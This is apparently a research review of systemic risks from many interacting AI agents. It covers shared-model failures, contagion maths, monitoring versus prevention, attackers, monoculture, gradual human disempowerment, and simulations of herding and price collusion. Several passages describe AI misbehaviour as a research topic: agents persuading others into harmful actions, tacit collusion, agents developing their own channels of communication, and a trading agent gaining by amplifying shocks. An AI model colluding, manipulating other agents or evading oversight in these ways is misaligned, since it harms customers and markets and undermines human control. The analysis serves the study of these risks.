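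They then prove that under their assumptions there is a floor. Each agent's harm has two parts: harm from its own faults, and harm from a shock that hits every agent on the shared model, such as a bad update. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

*M* × *q* / (1 − *τ*) + *μ*

where *M* is the harm that the shock does to each agent, *q* is the probability of the shock, *τ* (tau) marks where the worst cases begin, and *μ* (mu) is the average harm from an agent's own faults. (The formula holds if the shock is no more common than the worst cases.)

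In one example, the shock does 1 unit of harm and strikes in 3% of periods, and an agent's own faults do 0.15 units of harm on average, so the average harm is 0.18. Of the worst 5 periods in every 100, three contain the shock, which adds 0.6 to the average harm for those five. Adding agents evens out the harm from their own faults but doesn't reduce the harm from the shock, so the floor for the worst 5% of periods is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, over four times the overall average. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave an average of 0.752 for those periods.

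Running different models is an effective remedy in this version of the mathematics, because each shock can then hit fewer agents. It may not be enough once agents respond to each other. Nagaraj and Lee let each agent add a fraction *λ* (lambda) of the other agents' average harm to its own, as an agent might if it copied the others' alarm. This multiplies the floor by 1/(1 − *λ*), so a fraction of one half doubles it. If no shock is shared and the fraction never changes, copying raises the average harm but creates no especially bad days in a large group.

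The result changes if agents copy each other more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee raise the fraction from 0.1 to 0.6 in the worst 3% of periods and give every agent a different model with unrelated faults. Expected shortfall is then 0.29, compared with an average harm of 0.17, and adding agents does not close the gap. The savings agents behind the mass withdrawal could behave this way without sharing a supplier if each treated the others' withdrawals as a reason to withdraw. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in copying under stress a conjecture. If it is false, using different models remains a good defence against common failure.

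### Contagion

Failures can also cause one another. If each failure causes *R* further failures on average, one initial failure leads to *R* more, those lead to *R*² more, and so on. When *R* is below 1, the total, including the first failure, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

With *R* = 0.5, one failure leads to a total of 2 on average, and with *R* = 0.9 it leads to 10. When *R* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and failure can spread through the whole system. Small changes in *R* matter much more near 1. Raising *R* from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten failures, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 adds less than a quarter of one. A regulator who can estimate *R* only to within 0.1 might therefore be unable to tell whether failures will stay few or spread through the whole system.

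In Nagaraj and Lee's model, *R* is the number of other agents that a compromised agent can reach, multiplied by the chance that it compromises each of them. Permissions that let agents reach more agents therefore raise *R* directly. Suppose each agent can reach ten others and has an 8% chance of passing a fault to each, so that *R* is 0.8. If the company connects each agent to five more, *R* rises to 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1, even though the underlying AI model hasn't changed.

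Above the threshold, a large outbreak is possible but not certain. The share *S* of agents that it reaches solves the equation *S* = 1 − *e*^(−*RS*). This share is 31% at *R* = 1.2 and 80% at *R* = 2. When *R* is 2, a failure that starts at a random agent also has an 80% chance of setting off the large outbreak, and otherwise it dies out early. Dividing the agents into isolated groups limits the damage. With 16 equal groups, an outbreak that starts in one place reaches at most 5% of all agents.

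The groups have to be isolated from every route by which harm can spread between them. Agents that share no passwords or software may still read each other's messages, and a compromised agent can persuade another to take a harmful action with its own legitimate permissions. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, technical connections contribute 0.8 to *R* and persuasion contributes another 0.4. An inspector who checked only the technical connections would find the system safe, although the combined figure of 1.2 is above the threshold. Adding the two figures assumes that an agent persuaded to take a harmful action can then spread the technical fault as well. Without that assumption, the same system stays below the threshold.

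Treating *R* as fixed is a simplification. During a bank run, *R* may rise as frightened depositors watch each other, or fall when the government guarantees their deposits. It also may not be possible to estimate *R* from past data. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a shared fault, contagion and mutual imitation can all appear in aggregate records as a cluster of failures. These causes need different remedies, since using several suppliers does little to prevent imitation. To tell them apart, Nagaraj and Lee suggest deliberately varying which agents may contact each other and comparing the results.

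### When monitoring comes too late

Nagaraj and Lee's boldest claim is that no amount of monitoring can reduce the risk of irreversible harm. If irreversible actions occur at a constant rate *Λ* (capital lambda), the chance of at least one over a period *T* is

1 − *e*^(−*ΛT*)

At a rate of 2% a year, for instance, the chance over ten years is about 18%. In the model, adding monitors, having them check more often, or giving them more power to intervene doesn't change this figure. Only prevention, which means removing the action from the agent's reach, lowers the rate.

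The claim depends almost entirely on Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that the irreversible act takes no time and that its rate depends only on which actions are available to the agent. Under this assumption, a monitor detects the act only at the moment it is complete and cannot affect its rate, so it cannot affect its probability either. It remains unclear which real actions fit the assumption, though a payment that is final within a millisecond comes close and a house sale that takes six weeks does not.

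Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitoring can help when some time passes between starting an action and its becoming final, and that it helps more as this interval grows beyond the time needed to detect and react. They also count a compulsory delay or a confirmation step as prevention, because it changes what the agent can do alone. In terms of the bank's four levels of authority, requiring a customer's approval is prevention, while checking the transfer afterwards is monitoring. Their claim is therefore compatible with human review before an irreversible action.

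Their separate proof for a single agent also assumes that review cannot block the irreversible action. They acknowledge that if reviewers can block it with some probability, the result weakens in proportion. In their simulation, where reviewers stop 90% of the harmful actions they examine, more review does reduce catastrophes, but only to about 660 per million sessions. For a business that handles a million sessions a year, 660 irreversible disasters would still be a strong reason to prevent them in advance. Nagaraj and Lee observe that trading firms already do this by setting a hard limit that blocks an oversized order before it reaches the exchange, since nobody can undo the trade afterwards.

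The mass withdrawal falls outside the impossibility result because the damage built up over several minutes. In the model, harm of this kind can be prevented if detecting the problem and reacting to it take less time in total than the damage takes to occur. The agents requested $250 million in eight minutes, and the bank had $200 million ready. If the requests arrived at a steady pace, the cash ran out after 6.4 minutes. An automatic pause within two minutes could have kept the bank open, but a committee that met within the hour would have been too late.

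### Accidents and attackers

A fraudster can mislead all 25,000 savings agents by forging a single report of losses, which takes no more effort than misleading 25. Nagaraj and Lee base their distinction between accidents and attacks on this kind of advantage. In an accident, such as a faulty update, the trigger does not depend on the system's design, and the earlier formulas for common failure and contagion apply unchanged. An attacker studies the design first and picks the time and target that suit him, which lets him choose the probability of failure.

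They work out when a rational attacker would go for the shared model. Let attacking it do harm worth *M* to him for each of *K* agents, and let attacking a single ordinary target do harm worth *v*. The shared model is the better target when

*K* > (extra cost of attacking the shared model + *v*) / *M*

where the extra cost includes the greater risk of punishment. With invented figures, suppose the shared model yields $10,000 per agent and costs $5 million more to attack, while an ordinary target yields $200,000. The threshold is 520 agents. A supplier with 400 agents is not worth the trouble, and one with 5,000 is a very attractive target.

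Beyond the threshold, the attacker also tries harder as the prize grows. Adding agents therefore raises the lower bound on risk per agent until the attacker is making the greatest possible effort, whereas in an accident it does not change that bound. This result requires the prize, but not the cost of the attack, to grow with the number of agents. It is doubtful that the cost stays the same for a supplier that spends part of each new customer's fee on security, but this is more plausible for the forged report, which exploits the agents' authority without breaking into anything.

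Attackers also weaken two of the defences that work against accidents. Isolating groups from one another keeps a fault from spreading beyond the group where it starts, but an attacker who can get into all 16 groups at once can still cause the full 80% outbreak. The groups need separate passwords and suppliers so that an attacker has to break into each one separately. And when defenders spend more on detection, an attacker may turn to methods they cannot detect, including irreversible ones. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this happens if the attacker has a fixed amount of effort, but the result may not hold if better detection persuades the attacker to give up.

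Estimates based on past attacks may understate the worst losses, even with many years of data, because the attackers who cause those losses have different motives from most. Most attackers want money and choose easy targets, so most recorded losses are limited. In the model, the extreme losses come from a rarer attacker who wants disruption and cares little about the cost.

### Monoculture without any failure

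In all of these models, harm occurs only if something goes wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that reliance on one algorithm can make decisions worse even when the algorithm works as intended and no shock occurs. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

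Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that two firms hiring from the same pool will both rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people on average if each used its own human evaluator. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires later gets the next candidate on the same ranking, and no one independently checks whether the algorithm has overrated that candidate. Human evaluators each make more mistakes, but using separate ones gives the later firm a second opinion on the remaining candidates.

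A committee with two posts to fill illustrates the theorem. It ranks the candidates and hires the top one. For the second post, it can either hire the next person on the list or meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates from scratch. Under the theorem's conditions, the fresh ranking gives a better hire on average.

The proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that hires later must do better when its competitor used a less accurate ranking, since the competitor is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind. The theorem also applies only to some levels of accuracy. It does not cover an algorithm that ranks everyone perfectly, which would give both firms the best possible result.

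*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on this loss for any number of firms and sources of advice. When each firm picks its source of advice in its own interest, the people hired are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible arrangement. (Raghavan's co-author is Jon Kleinberg.)

The proof compares the firms' actual hires with those in the best arrangement. Firms ahead in the queue may already have hired some of the people a later firm would hire in the best arrangement. If these people account for at least half of the best total value, the actual hires, which include them, are also worth at least half. Otherwise, more than half of that total is still available to firms that switch to the advice they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm can gain by switching, the actual hires must already be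 worth more than half.

The bound requires that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put the better one ahead as behind, however it ranks the others. A good algorithm meets this condition easily, but a biased one may not. If a ranking systematically favours worse candidates, the guarantee weakens as the bias grows, and in the extreme case there is no limit on the loss.

Kleinberg and colleagues find their result reassuring, and it is for hiring in ordinary conditions, but it is less reassuring about stability. A market could lose nearly half its value and still satisfy the bound. The total also counts only the value to employers, so it omits the loss to an applicant whom the shared algorithm keeps out of every firm. No firm in the model can go bankrupt or cause another to fail. The 1,000 agents with $10 million each lose the same amount on average whether or not they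 share a model, so a bound on average losses would not distinguish the two cases.

### AI inside the financial authorities

The formulas depend on accurate inputs, which hardly exist for financial crises. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) therefore separate two kinds of work when considering where financial authorities should use AI. One is day-to-day supervision, such as detecting fraud and checking how individual banks manage risk, and the other is preventing and managing crises in the financial system as a whole. Their criteria for whether a task suits AI include how much relevant data exists, how stable the rules are, how clear the objective is, and how serious a mistake would be. The table applies these criteria and adds another of their concerns, how banks and markets react.

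| Feature of the task | Day-to-day supervision | Preventing and managing crises |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant data | Plentiful | Scarce, since a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43 |
| Rules | Mostly stable while a decision is pending | Change with events and politics |
| Objective | Follows a known rulebook | Clear only in general terms |
| Reaction of banks and markets | Usually minor | Can defeat the policy |
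| Cost of a mistake | Small | Up to trillions of dollars |

Banks and markets react to what an authority does, which is an especially awkward problem for a system that learns from the past. If an authority rescues banks in one crisis, bankers will expect a rescue in the next and may take more risk. A system trained on the earlier crisis would have learned how people behaved before they expected a rescue. Danielsson and Uthemann note that runs can occur even when everyone is fully rational, as in the mass withdrawal, so replacing nervous people with software would not necessarily prevent runs.

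An authority might respond by letting AI only advise on crises, but Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that this would last. As officials come to trust the system and depend on its analysis, they may have no alternative to its advice. The AI then effectively makes the decision, as it does when a bank customer presses "confirm" without reading. This is a prediction about institutions rather than a mathematical result, and an authority could resist such dependence by paying for enough independent expertise to reject the advice.

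Danielsson and Uthemann also expect the market for AI analysis to become concentrated, since it depends on scarce computing power, skilled staff and data, which favour large firms. If an authority uses the same system as the banks it supervises, it may discover their shared weakness only once a crisis has begun. In the formula for common failure, the supervisor then belongs to the same correlated group as the banks. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities also run alternative systems from several suppliers, trained on different data.

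### Electricity and welfare scenarios

Outside finance, researchers have fewer formulas and rely more on constructed scenarios. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) use two such scenarios in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* to look for emergent risks, which arise when several systems interact and which nobody could deduce by examining each system alone. They use "systemic risk" to mean potential harm to a large part of society, which is broader than its meaning in finance.

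In one scenario, Darius and colleagues identify four patterns in a smart grid, an electricity network in which software helps to balance supply and demand. Trading agents herd and make prices volatile. Agents keep prices high without any agreement to do so, which economists call tacit collusion. Different kinds of agents interact and make the market chaotic. Agents also develop ways to communicate among themselves.

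Two of these patterns, the chaotic market and tacit collusion, fit badly with the models of common failure and contagion. The chaotic market arises among *different* agents, so variety is not a complete cure. Tacit collusion can continue for years without any failures for *R* to multiply. The power supply and the agents keep working, but households pay too much. By the definition of stability used here, that is mainly an injustice rather than a threat to stability, unless people can no longer afford the electricity they rely on.

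The other scenario, set in social welfare, is about implicit social scoring, in which a rating of people emerges from interactions between AI agents. Suppose a benefits agent flags a claimant for late paperwork. A housing agent treats the flag as a sign of unreliability and puts her lower on its list, and a job-placement agent then finds that she has no stable address. No office has decided to score its citizens, and each agent has used a true and arguably relevant fact. A calculation that starts from the probability of a harmful action would be difficult here, because it is hard to say which of the three actions was the harmful one.

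## Arguments about gradual loss of human influence

An institution can keep running smoothly while it slowly stops needing the people it serves and then stops answering to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could cause this in economies, states and cultures, and that people might never recover their influence. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system disobeying. The loss of influence counts as harm to stability if people rely on an institution to answer to them as well as to deliver its services.

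The argument comes from the debate about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to such a catastrophe. On the decisive route, an abrupt event causes it, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a trigger that it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. In the paper's scenario for 2040, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

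Kasirzadeh's accumulative route still ends in a crash, which a sudden failure or contagion could trigger, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a route that needs no crash. In what they call relative disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than ever but have less and less say in how their society runs. In absolute disempowerment, people eventually struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

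The argument has four main steps:

1. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's labour, taxes and consent.
2. AI can replace much of what people contribute, so institutions will need them less.
3. Competition rewards organisations that hand decisions to AI and punishes those that hold back.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture make each other worse, until people can no longer reverse them.

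### Why institutions answer to people

People steer institutions openly when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' need for people matters even more. Wages have made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Businesses therefore depend on people to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers also gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

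The main evidence comes from rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Their governments have less need to tax citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, so they can ignore everyone else. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman because both are rich. A rich rentier state is the closer parallel to relative disempowerment, since its citizens can live comfortably without being able to vote the government out.

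Norway is a harder case for the argument because it has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. The comparison with rentier states therefore supports a link between how much a government needs its citizens and how much influence they have, but it doesn't show that an established democracy would stop being democratic if it no longer needed their taxes.

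*How to Count AIs*, a 2026 paper on the legal status of AI agents, offers a simpler reply: people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People probably will keep these powers formally. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but with politicians who rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. Votes also take effect only if officials and police carry out the result. Today, these jobs are done by people, who can refuse an unlawful order. If software did them, whether results were carried out and unlawful orders refused would depend largely on who controlled the software.

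### Whether AI will replace what people contribute

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could outperform people at nearly all mental work, which would leave workers few other tasks to move to. They illustrate this with a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. If that is right, rising wages give little assurance that wages will stay high.

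Even if people could live on shares in AI companies instead of wages, owning that wealth wouldn't guarantee that they kept their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI's abilities improve. For example, AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption in high-stakes fields lags decades behind invention, largely for safety reasons.

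They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. In a benefits office, calculating a payment is easy to check, while judging whether a couple has really separated is not. On this view, people would be needed longest for work that is hard to check. But a manager can hand over a task before AI does it well, and is least likely to notice the mistake when the results are hard to check.

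*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) concludes that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. This fits poorly with a decades-long lag in adoption, although a system can be essential without having decision-making authority.

Slow change would not refute an argument about gradual loss. It would give people more time to respond, which matters a great deal, but an organisation that takes ten years to adopt a system may also take ten years to get rid of it. Kapoor and colleagues regard today's institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and they criticise people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

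### The pressure to delegate

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems need not scheme to gain influence that people have "freely handed over". It warns that companies, governments and armed forces might have to use AI widely and cut back on expensive human checks, or else lose to rivals that do. Autonomous systems could then take over critical roles in society. The paper is a short consensus statement that describes this pressure without measuring it.

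Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why the pressure to replace people with AI could be strong. A company can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but have few such obligations for AI. And once people expect AI to take over a job, students stop training for it and employers stop teaching it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary.

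Keeping a person involved may not be enough to preserve human influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete against human-AI teams before they compete against AI alone. A faster team can win even when its work reflects human values less well than the work of people without AI.

A rule that binds every competitor could remove much of this pressure. If the law requires all banks to have a person approve large loans, no bank loses business to a rival by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues support rules of this kind but regard them mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. Countries that adopt such rules may also fall behind those that don't. The strength of the pressure therefore depends heavily on enforcement and international agreement, neither of which is assured.

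### An office that loses its caseworkers

No competitor can take a benefits office's claimants, so the pressure on the office comes mainly through its budget. A hypothetical office decides 60,000 claims a year. Each claim takes an hour, and each caseworker has 1,500 hours a year for claims, so the office employs 40 caseworkers.

The office then buys an AI system that drafts the decisions. Checking a draft takes 15 minutes, so ten caseworkers are enough, and the other thirty leave. The drafts are good, and two years later the office lets the system issue decisions itself and keeps people only to handle the 1,800 appeals a year. Each appeal takes two and a half hours, which is enough work for three caseworkers.

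In the sixth year, the council that runs the office discovers that the system misjudges claimants with irregular earnings and wants people to make the decisions again. It has the legal right to do this, but the three caseworkers can decide only 4,500 claims a year, or 7.5% of the total, and only if they stop hearing appeals. If training takes a year and one experienced caseworker can train four others at a time, the office could have 15 caseworkers after a year, enough to check every draft again, and the full 40 after two. In the meantime, the council must either let the faulty system make most decisions or keep most claimants waiting.

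Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how an organisation may keep both its legal authority over a system and the physical means to switch it off, yet find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a sequence in which institutions come to see human deliberation as a burden and delegate more, people's abilities decline, and eventually nobody can contest the decisions.

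The last claim in that chain is too strong for this office, which can recover in two years if it has someone to teach the newcomers. If its last three caseworkers retire, it must borrow trainers from neighbouring offices. There may be nobody to borrow if those offices bought the same system and the local college closed its course because the jobs had disappeared.

The office could have avoided most of this by keeping ten caseworkers and having them decide some claims by hand for practice. Those ten could have trained the other thirty within a year. This would have meant paying seven extra salaries, which are hard to justify in a budget when the system seems to work and the office next door manages with three caseworkers.

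### How losses in one area cause losses in another

If AI weakens people's position in the economy, the state could tax AI companies and support those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this may only shift the problem, because people who used to fund the state would come to depend on it. The state would then gain power over them as they lost power over it. *Position* urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens, but this tax has the same weakness, since a government that relied on the revenue would have less need of its citizens' taxes.

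Influence can also pass from the economy to politics and culture. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful ideas have had a natural limit, because a community that follows them too far tends to fail, and the ideas die out with it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas without people. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could easily imitate it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm was small. The case also falls far short of a culture that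 no longer needs people.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh consider only feedback that worsens the loss of influence. He points to the English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. The workers whom AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Differences between countries also make a uniform loss of influence worldwide unlikely. The European Union's stronger job protections, for example, might soften the shock.

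This is a serious gap in the argument, though Jedlička somewhat overstates it. Kasirzadeh does describe citizens who resist surveillance, but in her account the government responds with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss unrest, and expect that police with advanced AI could predict and suppress it. They also point out that unions lose leverage when employers can replace workers with AI. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, while institutions still need the people who resist.

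Jedlička also concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that early choices can become very hard to reverse, as when an Act of 1846 settled the width of Britain's railway tracks. He even accepts that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before a sudden revolt. His objections make a smooth, unopposed decline in human influence less likely, but they don't rule out a contested one.

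### Whether the loss would be permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki hold that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence over society's direction and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. These conditions are separate, as the invented office shows in its sixth year, when staff have little influence over decisions but can still rebuild what they have lost. Even a failure to recover by a particular date would not prove that recovery was impossible.

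By this standard, the claim that the loss would be effectively irreversible is the least well supported part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Much less evidence is needed for the weaker claim that people's influence could shrink while becoming harder to restore, and that would be enough to harm stability. Claimants who wait two years for correct decisions have lost something they relied on, even if the office eventually recovers.

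The critical essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the objection that people could respond to such problems as they emerge. It offers a guess that such outcomes are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Aviation and medicine show that institutions can learn to manage dangerous technology, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that safeguards can improve and still fall behind the systems they are meant to control. Responding this way works if the problems show up early, but in the invented office, the fault was discovered after most of the people who could have taken over had left.

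The same essay argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI reliably shares human aims, since people are often selfish and incompetent. This is a strong point, because if the office's system made half as many errors as its caseworkers had, most claimants would be better off. Kulveit and colleagues answer that each system can do exactly what its operators ask while the institution gradually stops serving people's interests. A system might apply a cruel rule perfectly. But the office can have both accurate decisions and the ability to change course if it pays for the seven extra caseworkers.

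### What would count as evidence

The theory of relative disempowerment is hard to test because its proponents expect growth, low crime and efficient services even as people lose influence. Good results in these areas are therefore not evidence against it, and researchers need to measure influence instead of welfare. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines the idea, and suggests that long-term studies might detect a loss of control before its worst effects.

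Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, but this seems a poor measure because people found laws hard to understand long before AI. Counting how often people follow AI's advice is not enough either. *Who's in Charge?* points out that deference is not in itself disempowerment, and a caseworker who accepts a correct draft is not disempowered by doing so.

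The table suggests observations that would help to settle the main disagreements.

| Disputed claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions answer to people because they need them | Democracies that come to rely less on taxing wages also become less responsive to voters | They stay equally responsive for decades |
| AI will remove that need | Wages' share of the economy falls far below 60% and stays there | The share holds steady while AI takes over many more tasks |
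| Human and organisational change will set the pace | Offices take many years to hand over decisions that AI can already make well | Offices hand them over within months, before rules and staffing adapt |
| Competition forces organisations to delegate | Those that keep human checks lose customers or funding to those that drop them | Those that keep checks do as well, or the law successfully requires checks of everyone |
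| Losses in one area spread to others | Companies that replace workers also get governments to weaken protections for human roles | Voters or unions use their remaining power to restore those roles |
| People cannot reverse the loss | Offices with money and time still fail to take work back | Offices regularly take it back |

Researchers could investigate the last of these without waiting for a crisis. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that organisations keep human expertise and test their procedures for working without an AI system. An office could switch its system off for one week a year and count how many claims its staff decide correctly. If the number fell every year, the office would be losing its ability to take the work back, even if the system performed well the rest of the time.

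## Experiments with interacting AI agents

Researchers can test whether AI agents herd, collude or copy one another's faults by putting several of them in a simulated market or team and recording what they do. Much of this work relates to a hypothesis from Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, that trading agents might collude or make shocks worse without being told to. Hall (2024) explained it in *Monsters in the deep?* using two imaginary trading programs, Val and Flo.

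Val is a program that trades on estimates of what assets are worth. It does this better than people, so investors move their money to programs like it and human traders leave the market. Once firms agree on the best way to build such a program, they have little reason to pay for a different one, and the market loses the variety that helps it absorb surprises. Hall compared this with the 1990s, when banks and funds hired mathematicians to make much the same trades, until crises in Asia and Russia nearly destroyed the hedge fund LTCM.

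Flo, a trading program, predicts what other traders will do. If it meets similar programs every day, cooperating with them may turn out to be its most profitable policy. Flo might also learn that it earns the most in turbulent markets. It would then gain from making a shock bigger, but nobody would notice this on an ordinary day.

Hall called this a thought experiment and said he saw nothing of the kind in the market. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, which is how easily traders can buy and sell (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). In its assessment that month, the Committee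 also considered what happens when several agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

### Herding in simulated markets

In June 2026 the BIS, the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank launched a simulated market as their own test of the hypothesis, but they have not yet published results. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, act as portfolio managers alongside simpler managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to find out what makes the agents' decisions move together, whether stress amplifies this, and whether anything can reduce it.

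The European Central Bank's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the experiment most like the mass withdrawal from the bank. Independent AI agents hold shares in a mutual fund and decide whether to redeem them for cash. The fund fails whatever the agents do if its investments are bad enough, and survives even when every agent redeems if they are good enough. In between, the fund's survival depends on how many agents redeem, as the bank's survival depended on how many customers withdrew.

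The ECB study compared agents that used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation, with agents that used language models. The Q-learning agents coordinated closely but were prone to behaviour like a bank run, and redeemed more than the fund's condition justified. The language-model agents were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was hard to predict because they formed different beliefs about what the others would do. Both kinds had the same goal in the same market, so the study concludes that the design of the AI is a source of instability.

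Neither kind is simply safer, which complicates a supervisor's job. A supervisor can at least prepare for a run that happens whenever a fund weakens to a certain point. The experiment is a simplified game in which the only decision is whether to stay or leave, while real investors have other options.

Other simulations suggest how language-model agents could come to act alike. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. In TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 investor agents, optimistic beliefs spread and produced self-reinforcing bubbles. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, agents with similar prompts (the written instructions a model receives) traded in similar ways. Two banks that buy models from different suppliers could therefore still end up with correlated agents if their staff write similar instructions. *Fin-Bias* found that models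 largely copy whatever analyst's rating appears in a report, even a fake one, which makes the fraudster's forged report of losses a more plausible trigger for a run.

### How two sellers can reach high prices without communicating

Two sellers can achieve the same result as collusion without talking, by reacting to each other's prices. Suppose two online shops sell the same kettle, and each sets either a high or a low price every morning. The table gives one shop's daily profit, in invented figures.

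| | Rival's price is high | Rival's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's price is high | $1,000 | $200 |
| Shop's price is low | $1,400 | $600 |

If the shops competed for only one day, each would do better with the low price whatever the other did, and both would earn $600. But they compete every day. Once one shop cuts its price, the other earns $600 by matching the cut and only $200 by keeping its price high, so it has good reason to match. A shop that cuts its price therefore gains $400 on the first day and then loses $400 on each day of the price war that follows.

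A Q-learning program can discover this without any idea of what a cartel is. For each price it could set after the recent prices it has seen, it keeps an estimate of the profit that will follow, and it updates the estimate every day:

New estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (today's profit + *δ* × best estimate for tomorrow)

Here *α* (alpha) is the speed of learning and *δ* (delta) is the weight on tomorrow's profit compared with today's. If *δ* is 0.95, keeping the price high forever is worth $1,000 / (1 − 0.95) = $20,000. If a cut leads to a two-day price war before both shops return to the high price, the cut is worth about $19,660, so the program does better without it. If the price war lasts only one day, the cut is worth $20,020, slightly more than keeping the price high. High prices can therefore last only if the response to a cut is long or severe enough.

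Calvano and co-authors showed in 2020 that Q-learning programs can reach this outcome by themselves. As Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer recount in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the programs set prices in a simulated market and, given enough time, kept them above the competitive level. When a rival cut its price, they cut theirs too, then gradually reversed the cuts over several periods. This pattern matters because high prices alone could mean only that the programs had not yet learned to compete.

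Critics doubted that the result would carry over to real shops, because Q-learning needs long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit it. *Institutional AI* (2026) adds that the stability of such high prices depends on the timing of moves and what the programs can observe. Language models remove the need for this training, because a shop can give one a paragraph of instructions and use it the same day.

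Fish and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in place of Q-learning. Two agents each set a price in 300 successive periods. They saw the prices and their own profits for the last 100 periods, could leave notes for themselves, and were instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention cooperation or identify the competitor as a computer, and the agents could not exchange messages.

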